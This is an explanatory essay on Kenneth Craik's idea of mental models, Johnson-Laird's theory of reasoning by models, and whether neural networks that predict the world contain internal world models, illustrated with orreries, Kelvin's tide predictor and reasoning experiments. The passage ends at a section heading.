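# Craik's mental models and whether neural networks that predict the world have internal models

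## What is a mental model, and why ask whether neural networks have one?

A mental model is a representation in the mind that shares the structure of what it represents, so a person can work out what will happen by running or inspecting the model instead of waiting to see. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that thought depends on such models, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the proposal into a theory of reasoning in the 1980s. A related term in artificial intelligence is "world model", which means a machine's representation of its environment. Neural networks now predict text, game moves and physical motion very well, and researchers disagree about whether they do so using anything Craik would have recognised as a model.

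The disagreement is easiest to see with two much simpler devices. An orrery is a clockwork solar system in which a hand crank turns gears that carry small planets round a small sun at speeds in the right proportion. An almanac is a printed table of where each planet will be on each day. Suppose that both give the correct position of Mars for every day of the next ten years. The orrery does this by going through a miniature version of the motion, and the ratio between two of its gears corresponds to the ratio between two orbital periods. Replacing one gear with a different one changes every later position of that planet. A misprint on one line of the almanac leaves all the other lines as they were, because no line depends on any other. Whoever compiled the almanac needed a theory of planetary motion, but the finished table gives positions without using one.

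In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks ways of representing the solar system by the questions they help a user answer. A lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers, ranks lowest, and Mitchell doubts that it deserves to be called a model. Above it come a static map, then an orrery, then a simulator that computes the gravitational forces. The simulator can help a user work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, but the orrery can't. So a device can share some of the structure of a process and lack the rest. Mitchell adds that maps and orreries are tools for a user, and that it is still poorly understood what plays the user's part when the model is inside a brain or a neural network.

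### Craik and his predecessors

Craik (1914–1945) grew up in Edinburgh, studied philosophy and psychology at the university there, and then joined the Psychological Laboratory at Cambridge, where he took a doctorate in 1940 on how vision adapts to light. His health kept him out of the armed forces. During the war he worked on the "human factor" in military control panels and cockpits (Science Museum Group, *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914–1945*) and wrote *The Nature of Explanation*, which contains his account of models. *Kenneth Craik (1914–1945)* (Mollon, 2020) highlights the "Cambridge Cockpit", a flight simulator for selecting and training pilots, which Craik designed around analogue feedback circuits. A flight simulator is a model in an engineering sense, since it has to respond to the controls as an aircraft would.

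According to the University of Cambridge (2015), Craik's wartime studies led him to treat the human operator as one component in a control system. A gunner following an aircraft sees how far the sight is off target, moves a handle, then sees the new error and moves the handle again. The gunner and the machinery form a single loop, and both can be described in the same terms. In 1944 the Medical Research Council made Craik the first director of its Applied Psychology Unit. On 7 May 1945, the eve of VE Day, he was cycling to dinner at his college when a car door opened and threw him under a lorry. He died in hospital at the age of 31.

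Craik's reputation grew largely after his death, partly through other people's efforts. Collins (2012), in *An asymmetric relationship*, describes how the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch helped make Craik a founding figure of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Craik's claim that modelling is central to thought was part of what attracted McCulloch, and it fitted views he already held.

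Others before Craik had suggested that thinking works through something structured like its object. In 1896 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described reasoning as forming a diagram of what the premises state, noticing relations in it that the premises never mentioned, and experimenting on it mentally to see whether those relations always hold. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the modern theory, treats this as the first statement of the idea. The physicist Heinrich Hertz, in his *Principles of Mechanics*, used the word *Bild* (picture) for a representation whose parts stand in the same relation to one another as the objects they represent, as McCall explains in *The Points of the Picture*. Wittgenstein made a similar claim about language in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, where he refers to Hertz's "dynamical models" and says that a picture is a model of reality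 whose elements correspond to objects. Craik added a mechanism, proposing that the nervous system is itself a physical machine whose workings parallel events outside it.

### How a neural network learns to predict

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Along the way it computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which depend on the input. It computes each one by multiplying earlier numbers by coefficients, called *weights*, and adding up the results, usually followed by a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of weights or more, but a network with two is enough to show how training works.

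A ball rolls along a track at a steady speed. The network receives the ball's position at two successive seconds, *p* and *q*, and has to output its position one second later. It computes a single activation, *h* = *a*·*p* + *b*·*q*, and outputs *q* + *h*. The weights *a* and *b* both start at zero.

In one training example, a ball is at 10 cm, then 14, then 18. With both weights at zero the network outputs 14, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. *Gradient descent* reduces this error by calculating how steeply it would rise or fall if each weight grew slightly, then moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Here the slope is 2 × (14 − 18) × 10 = −80 for *a* and 2 × (14 − 18) × 14 = −112 for *b*. Moving each weight against its slope by one thousandth of the slope's size gives *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.112. The output becomes about 16.4, and the squared error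 falls to about 2.7.

The forecast for this ball has improved, but the network has learned nothing useful about rolling. For a slower ball, at 100 cm and then 101, it would output about 120 when the right answer is 102. Infinitely many pairs of weights predict the first ball perfectly, since any pair for which 10*a* + 14*b* = 4 will do. Only training on balls with various positions and speeds narrows them down. Given enough small steps, the weights approach *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, the one pair that is right for every ball. The activation *h* then equals *q* − *p*, the distance the ball covered in the last second, which is its speed. The training procedure only reduced prediction error, but the network came to compute the ball's speed because the examples were varied enough to require it.

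Language models learn in the same way from a different task, *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If that token is "table" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.69. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this error across a vast body of text. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, although the task was not designed to teach a network how an environment behaves. Tokens can also represent moves in a board game or turns on a taxi journey, and several of the most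 informative experiments train networks on sequences of these.

We can see what *h* stands for in the ball network, but nobody can do this for a network with thousands of activations at each stage, so researchers use two tools to find out. One is a *probe*, a simple function trained separately to read some fact about the world from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain that the probe has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the fact itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. They add that an equally simple function of the raw input should not be able to recover the same fact. The ball network fails this test because one subtraction of its inputs gives the speed, so finding the speed in *h* is not a significant result.

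A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the rest of the network might not use it. An *intervention* tests whether it does by changing an activation and observing the output. For the ball at 10 and then 14, *h* is 4 and the output is 18. If the experimenter changes *h* to 6, the output becomes 20, which is the correct next position for a ball that reached 14 at a speed of 6. So the output depends on *h* in the same way that a ball's next position depends on its speed.

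### Two criteria for having a model

The orrery and the almanac both meet what can be called the *predictive criterion*, under which a system has a model of a process if it forecasts the process correctly, however it does so. Only the orrery meets the *structural criterion*, which requires something in the system to work the way the process does in the aspects that matter. Craik's criterion is the structural one, or close to it.

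A system can predict accurately without sharing the structure of what it predicts, or share that structure and still predict badly. An orrery with a slightly miscut gear is built roughly right, but its planets get further from their true positions each year. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe correctly by looking it up in a table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. They treat accuracy on a given set of questions as a fact about behaviour, whereas the arguments about world models are mostly about how a system works inside.

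The almanac and the orrery also show why the difference matters in practice, since it affects whether good performance will carry over to cases unlike those already tested. The almanac has no answer for a date after its last page, while the orrery needs only more turns of the crank. Neural networks rarely fail so openly, because they produce an output for any input. Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but its developers found that it tended to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. Another system played the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, a change that would hardly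 trouble a person.

Neither system was strictly a lookup table, since both could handle new images. They seem to have relied on rules of thumb that held in training but not outside it. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* calls a large collection of such rules "bags of heuristics", which together give mostly right answers without forming one consistent picture, and reports that today's generative systems appear to work this way. If so, the question is harder than the choice between orrery and almanac suggests, because a big enough bag of heuristics could pass many tests before anyone found a case where it fails.

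Imitation has limits too. The orrery stays right on new dates because its gears match the periods of the planets, which stay the same. If a passing star disturbed the orbit of Mars, the orrery would be as wrong as the almanac. A system that works the way the process does may stay right when conditions change, provided the change falls within what it imitates, whereas stored answers stay right only if the new case happens to have the same answer as an old one.

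### What AI researchers mean by a "world model"

Technical papers on artificial intelligence now regularly mention Craik at the start. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with the idea that an organism tries out alternatives on an internal model before it acts, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) cites him together with Johnson-Laird. Interest in internal models has not been continuous, however. According to Quanta Magazine, programmers in the 1960s wrote small models of the world by hand, such as the tabletop of blocks in the program SHRDLU, but could not extend them to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models and argued that the world is its own best model. Interest returned with neural networks, which could learn their representations from data.

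Researchers who trace world models to Craik still disagree about what the term means. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost any competent network might meet that definition. *Agentic World Modeling* describes how this looseness leads researchers to use different tests. A vision researcher judges a world model by how realistic its images look, someone who trains agents judges it by whether performance on a task improves, and the two sets of results cannot be compared. Both tests check what a system produces, so both belong with the predictive criterion.

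*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) comes closer to the structural one. It separates world models meant for understanding, which are useful because they represent the hidden state and causes of a situation, from those meant for prediction, which are useful because they generate what comes next. It argues that understanding should come first, because a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden state or gets the effects of an action wrong.

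Researchers also differ on whether a world model must represent the effects of actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a world model normally has to represent how each available action would change the environment. Li and colleagues deliberately require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Craik's best-known sentence on the subject fits the stricter usage, since the small-scale model he describes includes the organism's own possible actions as well as the world outside it. A network could therefore meet Li and colleagues' requirement and still lack part of what Craik described.

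## What did Craik mean by a model?

Craik (1943) sets out his account in one short chapter of *The Nature of Explanation*, "Hypothesis on the nature of thought". He assumes that there is an external world and that events in it have causes, then asks what kind of physical system could do what thought does. He begins with prediction, which he considers one of the most fundamental properties of thought.

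An engineer who wants to know whether a planned bridge will hold a train could build it and send a train across, but engineers usually calculate the answer instead, which is cheaper. Craik divides this process into three stages. In *translation*, the engineer represents the girders, the spans and the weight of the train as numbers or other symbols. In *inference*, the engineer calculates other symbols from these, such as one for the strain on a particular girder. In *retranslation*, the engineer builds to the design, or at least recognises that an event matches what the symbols predicted. The result resembles that of a physical trial, even though there was never a bridge inside the engineer's head.

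Craik saw the same stages in machines. An operator turns facts into gear positions, the gears move one another to new positions, and the operator turns those positions back into facts. He proposed that the brain works similarly. The sense organs turn external events into patterns of nervous activity, these patterns excite others, and some of those excite the muscles. Nobody needs to interpret the symbols in the middle stage, because one pattern causes the next much as one gear turns another.

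### Working in the same way

Craik defines a model as "any physical or chemical system which has a similar relation-structure" to the process it represents. By this he means that the model "works in the same way as the process it parallels", not that some separate, non-physical thing accompanies it. The similarity only has to hold "in the aspects under consideration" at the time.

Craik requires a model to work in the same way as the thing it models, so a mere likeness doesn't qualify. A painting of a harbour at high water looks like the harbour, but nothing in it moves, so nobody can use it to find out when the water will fall. He requires the match only in certain aspects, so a model need not be a duplicate. Craik mentions that the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* used a model in a tank. A small hull can show how water flows round a large one without having cabins or engines. It could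 not have shown the designers how hot the engine room would get, and for that purpose it would not have been a model of the ship.

Craik also mentions the anti-aircraft predictor, a device that worked out where to aim a gun so that the shell would hit a moving aircraft. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes 12 seconds to arrive, the gun has to point 1,200 metres ahead of the aircraft. The predictor can work this out without resembling an aircraft. It needs only a quantity that grows over time as the distance flown does, and that it can run 12 seconds ahead of the real flight.

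Similarity runs both ways, though, so if the hull in the tank works like the liner, the liner also works like the hull. Craik accepts this and says that the only logical ground for calling one of them the model is that it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient. He gives the same reason for thinking that nervous systems contain models, since such models let a person try one bridge design after another without building any of them. These advantages explain why the small hull serves as the model, but not why it is a model of that liner rather than of the many other things it resembles, an objection that later philosophers raised.

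### Where models break down

Craik says that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, because its properties differ from those of the process it imitates. The anti-aircraft predictor, for example, breaks down when the pilot turns. Craik wanted people to look for where his own theory breaks down, too. He complained that earlier writers had asserted that the mind is mechanical when they should have worked through the hypothesis's consequences to see exactly where it fails.

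He also asked why one physical system should ever work like another. He answered that everything consists of a few kinds of elementary particle, so the same simple relations recur. For example, two bars placed end to end add their lengths, whatever they are made of. A pool emptying and charge leaking from a cat's electrified fur also parallel each other, although nobody designed them to. Craik thought this explanation was sufficient, but he called his guesses about why there are so few kinds of particle very speculative.

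Some systems can imitate far more processes than others. If someone tried to find out whether the whole numbers go on for ever by piling up bricks, the pile would fall over or the bricks would run out, for reasons that have nothing to do with numbers. Craik imagined a machine that represents cubing by moving pointers along three axes, which would have to stop once the cube was as big as the machine. A machine that multiplies by picking up gear teeth could keep going as long as it had enough dials. He thought the brain has the same advantage, because it only has to produce combinations of active nerve cells, not the objects they represent. The brain is still limited because some cells are too far apart to excite one another and because excitation fades. He connected these limits with failures of association and with forgetting, and writing things down helps with both.

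### Causes and contradictions in the brain

A model of the world has to represent causes. Craik proposed that a causal process among the active elements of the brain represents causation outside it. If rain makes a road slippery, the pattern of activity that stands for rain should cause the pattern that stands for a slippery road, so the brain does not need a further symbol meaning "causes".

He treats contradiction the same way. Suppose three neural patterns, A, B and C, interact to yield A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. If they represent the heights of three people, the first two results imply that A and C are equal, which contradicts the third. According to Craik, the patterns cannot all stay active together, and this clash is what inconsistency is in a brain. He also requires what he calls unique determination, which means that a symbol or neural pattern should not represent two distinct kinds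 of thing, because it would then be liable to mislead.

Craik only sketched this part of the chapter, and he described no circuit in which the clash would occur. People also often hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing. He admitted that the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology was scanty. He had some indication that nerve activity parallels the stimuli that cause it, but this is much weaker than evidence that the brain runs a model forward.

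### The small-scale model

Later writers most often quote a passage at the end of the chapter, where Craik supposes that an organism carries in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions". The organism could then try out alternatives, choose the best, use what it knows of the past, and react to situations before they arise. He thought that animals do this to a lesser extent, since an animal that can represent a danger in advance can avoid it without repeated bad experiences.

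Craik also mentions the organism's own actions, which aren't part of his definition of a model. A hiker deciding whether to jump a stream needs to represent the stream's width and depth, but also how far a jump would carry her and what would happen if she fell short. A weather forecaster's model can leave the forecaster out because nothing the forecaster does will change tomorrow's wind. We would need separate evidence to show that neural networks ever try out actions in the way the hiker does.

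### A machine that adds up the tide

Craik's fullest example of a model is the tide predictor that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the 1870s. The sea at a port rises and falls under several regular influences at once. In many places the largest is the main lunar tide, which peaks every 12.42 hours, and the main solar tide, which peaks every 12.00 hours, is often the next largest. Adding one wave for each influence gives the height of the water at time *t*:

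*h*(*t*) = sum of *A* cos(*wt* + *p*)

Here *A* is the wave's amplitude, the height of its crest above the average level. Its speed *w* is 360 degrees divided by its period, and *p* is its angle at the start. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *Tide Prediction* gives the speed of the lunar wave as 28.984 degrees an hour, while the solar wave's speed is exactly 30.

*Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute* (Woodworth, 2020) describes how the machines compute this sum with brass and wire. Each wave has a rotating crank with a pin that slides in a horizontal slot, so the turning crank moves a pulley up and down. The numbers of teeth on the gears determine how fast the crank turns. The operator sets the amplitude by moving the pin nearer to the centre or further out, and the starting angle by turning the crank. A wire with one end fixed runs over and under all the pulleys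 to a pen at the other end. When a pulley moves, it takes up or lets out wire on both sides, so the pen moves by exactly twice the sum of the pulleys' movements (American Mathematical Society, *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III*).

Two pulleys are enough to show the most familiar pattern in the tides. At Liverpool, the lunar wave has an amplitude of 3.13 metres and the solar wave 1.01 metres. Let both waves peak at hour zero, so *p* is zero for each.

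| Hours from start | Lunar wave (m) | Solar wave (m) | Water level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.13 | +1.01 | +4.14 |
| 6.21 | −3.13 | −1.00 | −4.13 |
| 173.88 | +3.13 | −1.01 | +2.12 |
| 180.09 | −3.13 | +1.01 | −2.12 |
| 360.18 | +3.13 | +1.01 | +4.14 |

At first the waves rise and fall together, producing spring tides, and the water drops about 8.3 metres between high and low tide. A week later the lunar wave has completed 14 cycles and the solar wave nearly 14 and a half, so one rises as the other falls. This produces neap tides, with a drop of only about 4.2 metres. The waves come back into step after 1 ÷ (1/12.00 − 1/12.42) hours, which is about 355 hours or 14.8 days. The two-pulley machine reproduces this fortnightly cycle because its two movements drift in and out of step, as the lunar and solar tides do in the sea, even though no part of it turns once in 14.8 days.

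Kelvin's first full machine had ten such components, and the largest ever built had 62 and weighed seven tonnes. According to the Science Museum's *Kelvin's second tide predictor, 1873*, that machine could calculate up to a year of a harbour's tides in four hours, over two thousand times faster than the tides themselves. Arthur Doodson, who ran the Liverpool work, reported that two of his machines came within 1.5 centimetres and one minute of a direct calculation of the same sum. His comparison measures how accurately the machines added, but not how well the sum matches the real tides.

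### The machine and the tide table

Operators used these machines mainly to produce printed tide tables. They first set the pulleys to add up the rates at which the waves were rising or falling, and noted each time the total rate was zero, usually four times a day. They then reset the machine for heights and read off the height at each of those times. A year's table for one port therefore lists about 1,460 times and heights, and at those times it is as accurate as the machine.

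Unlike the table, the machine has parts that can be changed separately. If the operator slides the solar pin to the centre of its crank, the solar wave disappears, and every high tide in the two-pulley example comes out at 3.13 metres, with no springs or neaps. No entry in the table corresponds to the sun. Its contribution is mixed into every height, so a reader who wanted to remove it would have to work out the separate waves again. The operator can also set the machine for another port by changing only the amplitudes and starting angles, because the speeds are the same everywhere. During the Second World War, the Liverpool staff used rough constants from the Admiralty to predict the tides for the D-Day landings without knowing the name of the place, which they could not have done with a table for Liverpool.

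### How much structure does the tide predictor share?

Craik chose the tide predictor to show that a model can work like its object without looking like it. Astronomers had calculated the speeds used in the machine's settings from the motions of the sun and moon, while the amplitudes and starting angles came from tide gauges at each port. In Doodson's method, assistants called computers, most of them women, took 8,640 hourly water levels covering 360 days and spent about ten working days extracting some 40 waves from them. In Craik's terms, much of the work was translation, done before the machine ran.

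The gear speeds are a good example of shared structure. Merz (1906) wrote in a history of European thought that Laplace and his successors showed that the tides are a problem of dynamics and can be resolved into periodic movements that depend on the rotation of the earth and the revolutions of the moon and earth. The gears therefore turn at speeds that match the motions that cause the tides. This matters because enough waves of arbitrary speeds could fit almost any record, even one unrelated to the moon.

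The lunar wave at Liverpool has an amplitude of 3.13 metres because of the way the ocean tide enters the Irish Sea and meets its coasts. No part of the machine represents the sea or the coasts, and the amplitude comes from a pin that somebody set to match the records. If engineers closed off part of the estuary with a barrage, the machine would go on drawing the old tides until someone measured the new ones. The gears don't produce the slow change in the lunar amplitude from year to year either, so operators entered it by hand from a card.

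The pulleys also move independently of one another, whereas waves in shallow water interact. A high lunar tide, for example, deepens the water and so changes the solar wave travelling through it. Designers added short-period pulleys for the extra waves that shallow water creates, which improved the forecasts, but the pulleys still did not affect one another. Doodson doubted that the machines could simulate tides in estuaries, however many components they had.

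On a strict reading of Craik, the parts of a model must depend on one another as the causes in the real process do. His statement that a model works in the same way as the process supports this reading, as does his proposal that causal interaction in the brain represents causal interaction outside it. By this standard, Kelvin's machine is a fair model of the astronomical cycles behind the tides but hardly a model of the sea.

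On a more lenient reading, a model only has to combine its ingredients in the same form as the process does, wherever the ingredients come from. Craik says that the tide predictor works like the tide in "certain essential respects", namely that it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely matches the tide level at every moment. He doesn't mention currents or coastlines. This strongly supports the lenient reading, because the tide predictor is his own example, and he is unlikely to have meant a definition that his best example fails.

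The lenient reading is too lenient if it requires only a matching output. Suppose a workshop cut one large wheel whose rim followed next year's tides at Liverpool, so that a rod resting on it rose and fell exactly with the sea. Its maker could have copied the curve from the pen trace of a real predictor. If a matching output were enough to make a working physical device a model, the wheel would be one, and Craik's criterion would be the same as the predictive one. The lenient reading can exclude the wheel, which combines no oscillations, if it keeps the part of Craik's sentence about combining them as well as the part about the result.

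Much of the remaining disagreement depends on which aspect someone has in mind. The tide predictor passes even the demanding test if the aspect is how lunar and solar waves add up on an open coast, because the waves there add in nearly the same way as in the machine. It fails both tests if the aspect is how a particular estuary responds to the moon's pull. Craik lets the model's user choose the aspect. No engineer has made that choice for a brain or a trained network, so anyone applying his definition to a network should say which aspect they mean before looking for a match.

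### Prediction and regulation

Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, draws three ideas from Craik: mental representations are models in the brain that use their structural similarity to what they represent; their main function is prediction; and the brain's fundamental task is regulation, or keeping the organism stable when conditions disturb it. Williams emphasises that Craik was trying to explain what intelligent animals can do, rather than how thoughts acquire their meaning.

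Williams does not think that predicting something shows that an animal has a model of it. A dog that has learned that a bell comes before food gets ready to eat when it hears the bell. In a sense the dog predicts the food, but its behaviour has only become sensitive to a correlation, and Williams argues that saying it has a small-scale model would explain nothing further. The behaviourists, who dominated psychology when Craik was writing and tried to explain behaviour without mental representations, could account for such a dog, so Craik must have meant a more flexible kind of prediction. Williams calls it "counterfactual competence", the ability to predict the results of actions nobody has tried yet. His best evidence is Craik's statement that nervous systems model things because they permit the trial of alternatives, as in bridge design.

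If Williams is right, some of Craik's examples are better than others. A designer can reshape the hull in the tank and see what difference it makes, and an engineer can thicken a girder on paper. The operator of a tide predictor can move any pin, but the machine doesn't show which pins to move, or how far, to represent a new barrage. It meets the lenient reading of Craik's definition but lacks much of the ability that, on this account, led him to look for models in the brain.

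Williams came to think that planning was only part of what Craik meant. The anti-aircraft predictor does not choose between actions. In a manuscript unfinished at his death, Craik wrote that prediction can also make up for delays in the nervous system. If a signal takes a tenth of a second to have its effect, a ball travelling at 20 metres a second moves two metres in that time, and a catcher who reached for where it had been would miss. A model that runs faster than the ball can predict the ball's present position.

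The evidence for the third idea, regulation, comes mostly from writings published after Craik's death, in which he described the brain as an automatic regulating system. He saw opening a window when too hot as continuous with the body's own control of its temperature. Williams had earlier compared the brain, as Craik described it, to an engineer, but dropped the comparison because most engineers build things and brains don't obviously do anything similar. Williams grants that regulation is not central to *The Nature of Explanation* and that others had the idea before Craik. But the book's chapter on thought does mention survival value, so regulation is a reasonable account of what Craik believed models were for, though it isn't part of his definition of a model.

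Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, thinks that readers interpret Craik's theory too narrowly when they treat it as a forerunner of theories about everyday reasoning. He points out that the word "mental" occurs once in the chapter and "neural" eight times, and that the discussion begins with the design of bridges. He reads Craik as meaning to cover all of science and mathematics. Craik's definition applies to any physical system, not only to minds, so a computer running a neural network is at least the kind of thing that could have a model.

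Craik also did not think that someone has to design a model. In a later chapter, which Williams quotes, he suggested that a brain of randomly connected synapses might become orderly enough through experience. He had deliberately avoided committing to any detailed account of how synapses work, and he did not say what kind of experience would be enough.

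## What did Johnson-Laird make of the idea in the 1980s?

Craik explained what a model is and why an animal would benefit from one, but he said little about how a person who hears a few sentences draws a conclusion that isn't stated in any of them. Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist then at the University of Sussex, took up that problem. In *Mental Models in Cognitive Science* (1980), he quoted Craik's passage about the small-scale model and illustrated it with a robot that his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins had designed.

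The robot moves about on a table and rings a bell when it reaches an edge, although it has no sensor for edges. As it moves, its main wheels turn two smaller wheels, which shift a sheet of sandpaper on the robot's base. The small wheels always touch the spot on the paper that matches the robot's position on the table. The paper is twice as thick at its border, and when a small wheel reaches the thick part, it closes a circuit that rings the bell.

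By Craik's definition the sandpaper is a model of the table top, but the robot can do little with it. It can't find out what would happen if it turned left without turning left. If somebody picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere, the sandpaper would go on tracking its old journey. Johnson-Laird thought that few of his colleagues would doubt the power of internal models. He wanted to know what form they take in the mind and how people use them to think.

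### Reasoning without rules of inference

Johnson-Laird responded to the idea most fully in his book *Mental Models* (1983), which grew out of seven talks at Stanford University early in 1980, according to *A Model Science* in the London Review of Books. He kept Craik's idea that a representation has a structure corresponding to that of what it represents, but he changed the account of inference. According to *What are mental models?*, Craik thought that human reasoning used verbal rules. This fits part of Craik's chapter, which describes inference as a step from some symbols to others, although Craik also wanted that step to be a physical process that parallels events in the outside world.

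Until about 1980, most psychologists assumed that people have a *mental logic*, a set of formal rules for drawing conclusions from the form of the premises, regardless of their content. For example, one rule lets people infer "A" from "A or B" and "not B". Johnson-Laird had himself proposed a mental logic in a 1975 paper, as he later noted.

He soon came to think that people could do without one. *The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) starts from the principle that a conclusion follows from some premises if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. Anyone who grasps this can reason in three steps. They imagine a situation that fits the premises, notice something in it that the premises didn't mention, and then try to imagine another situation that fits the premises but makes that observation false. If they find such a *counterexample*, they drop the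 conclusion.

*Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) later summarized the theory in three main assumptions. First, each model represents one possibility, meaning what a set of more detailed situations has in common. A model of a cup beside a jug leaves open how far apart they are. Second, models are as *iconic* as possible. This is Peirce's word for representations whose structure corresponds to that of their object. Some things, such as "not", have no iconic form, so a model may need an added symbol for them. Third, models normally represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. Johnson-Laird calls this the principle of truth, and he added it after the 1983 book.

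### One layout or two

Suppose someone describes a table. The jug is to the right of the cup, and the plate is to the left of the cup. The knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. Where is the knife in relation to the fork? A listener can place the objects one at a time, and the description allows only one arrangement.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back row | plate | cup | jug |
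| Front row | knife | | fork |

Once the listener has placed all the objects in the layout, they can tell that the knife is to the left of the fork, even though the speaker never said so.

Suppose the speaker had said that the plate is to the left of the jug, rather than to the left of the cup. The plate could then be on either side of the cup, so the listener would need two models.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
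|---|---|---|---|
| First model, back row | plate | cup | jug |
| First model, front row | knife | | fork |
| Second model, back row | cup | plate | jug |
| Second model, front row | | knife | fork |

The knife is to the left of the fork in both models, so the answer is the same, but a careful listener has to check both. If the fork is in front of the cup instead of the jug, the knife is to the left of the fork in the first model and to the right in the second, so no conclusion follows about which side of the fork the knife is on.

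Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird used problems like these to compare mental models with mental logic, and published the work in 1989. By then Johnson-Laird had moved to the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, which Craik had directed. In the experiment Johnson-Laird (1988) reported in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, 18 adults each solved four problems of each kind. They were right on 70 per cent of the one-model problems, 46 per cent of the two-model problems that had an answer, and 8 per cent of the two-model problems that had none.

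A theory based on rules predicts a different order of difficulty for the first two problems. The reasoner needs a rule that, roughly, if one object is to the left of another, whatever is in front of the first is to the left of whatever is in front of the second. In the two-model problem, the speaker states that the plate is to the left of the jug, so the reasoner can apply the rule immediately. In the one-model problem, the reasoner must first work this out from the position of the cup, which takes more steps and should make the problem harder, but people found it easier.

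One weakness of the comparison is that the two-model problem also contains a useless premise, the position of the cup, which may itself have made the problem harder. Later experiments that Johnson-Laird describes help to answer this objection. They used a variant of the one-model problem in which, in terms of the table above, the fork goes in front of the cup. There is still only one layout, but the jug is now irrelevant and the reasoner no longer needs the extra step. The researchers found no reliable difference in difficulty between this variant and the original. So a useless premise by itself does not seem to make a problem much harder, nor does saving a step seem to make it much easier.

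In an earlier study, Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird tested what people remember of such descriptions. They read descriptions of layouts aloud to twenty people, who judged whether a diagram fitted each one. After eight descriptions, the participants took a surprise memory test. They ranked four versions of a description by how closely each resembled what they had heard: the original, a reworded version that was true of the same layout, and two with a different meaning. When the description fitted one layout, people ranked both accurate versions above the other two on 88 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent when it fitted two. But they were worse at telling the original from the rewording when the description fitted one layout, ranking the original higher on 68 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent when it fitted two.

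This crossover is hard to explain if people store every description in the same way. Johnson-Laird concluded that people build a model when they can, and that the model preserves the arrangement but not the wording. When a description is ambiguous, they tend to give up on the model and keep the sentences. The result is useful because the evidence for two kinds of representation comes from the kinds of mistake people make, not from how many questions they answered correctly.

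### A syllogism and its counterexample

The theory also covers *syllogisms*, arguments from two premises containing words such as "all" and "some". Suppose that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and some of the gourmets there are Italians. Each entry in the table below stands for one person. The number of people is arbitrary, because a few are enough to represent "all" or "some".

| Person | First model | Second model |
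|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frenchman, gourmet, Italian | Frenchman, gourmet |
| 2 | Frenchman, gourmet, Italian | Frenchman, gourmet |
| 3 | Frenchman, gourmet | Frenchman, gourmet |
| 4 | | gourmet, Italian |
| 5 | | gourmet, Italian |

The first model is the simplest because it uses the same people for both premises. It suggests that some of the Frenchmen are Italians. The second model also fits both premises, but none of its Frenchmen are Italian. It is therefore a counterexample to that conclusion, and nothing definite follows about the two groups.

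Most participants in the experiment that Johnson-Laird describes reached the right answer. Others received the same problem with "wine-drinkers" in place of "Italians", and most of them wrongly concluded that some of the Frenchmen drink wine. On his account, both groups began with the same sort of model, but people looked for an alternative only when the conclusion sounded absurd. Formal rules would treat the two problems alike, since they have the same form.

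Some syllogisms need only one model and others need two or three. Johnson-Laird reported how often people in four experiments drew a correct conclusion from each kind.

| Participants | One model | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students in New York | 92% | 46% | 28% |
| 20 students in Milan | 80% | 20% | 9% |
| 20 Italians with ten seconds per answer | 62% | 20% | 3% |
| 19 children aged 11 to 12 | 58% | 0% | 0% |

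Every participant did best on the one-model problems. The trend is large and regular, but the number of models for each syllogism comes from the theory, so someone who counted the models differently could not use these results the same way. The spatial problems are more convincing on this point because anyone can draw the layouts and count them.

Some psychologists proposed that people represent syllogisms as overlapping circles, one for each group. Johnson-Laird objected that people who hear that some parents are drivers and that all drivers are scientists almost always conclude that some parents are scientists, not that some scientists are parents. Both conclusions are valid, and the circles support them equally. The circles match the logical relations between the groups but don't explain why people prefer one conclusion. A structure can therefore correspond to the situation without being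 the one that the reasoner uses.

### Mistakes that the theory predicted

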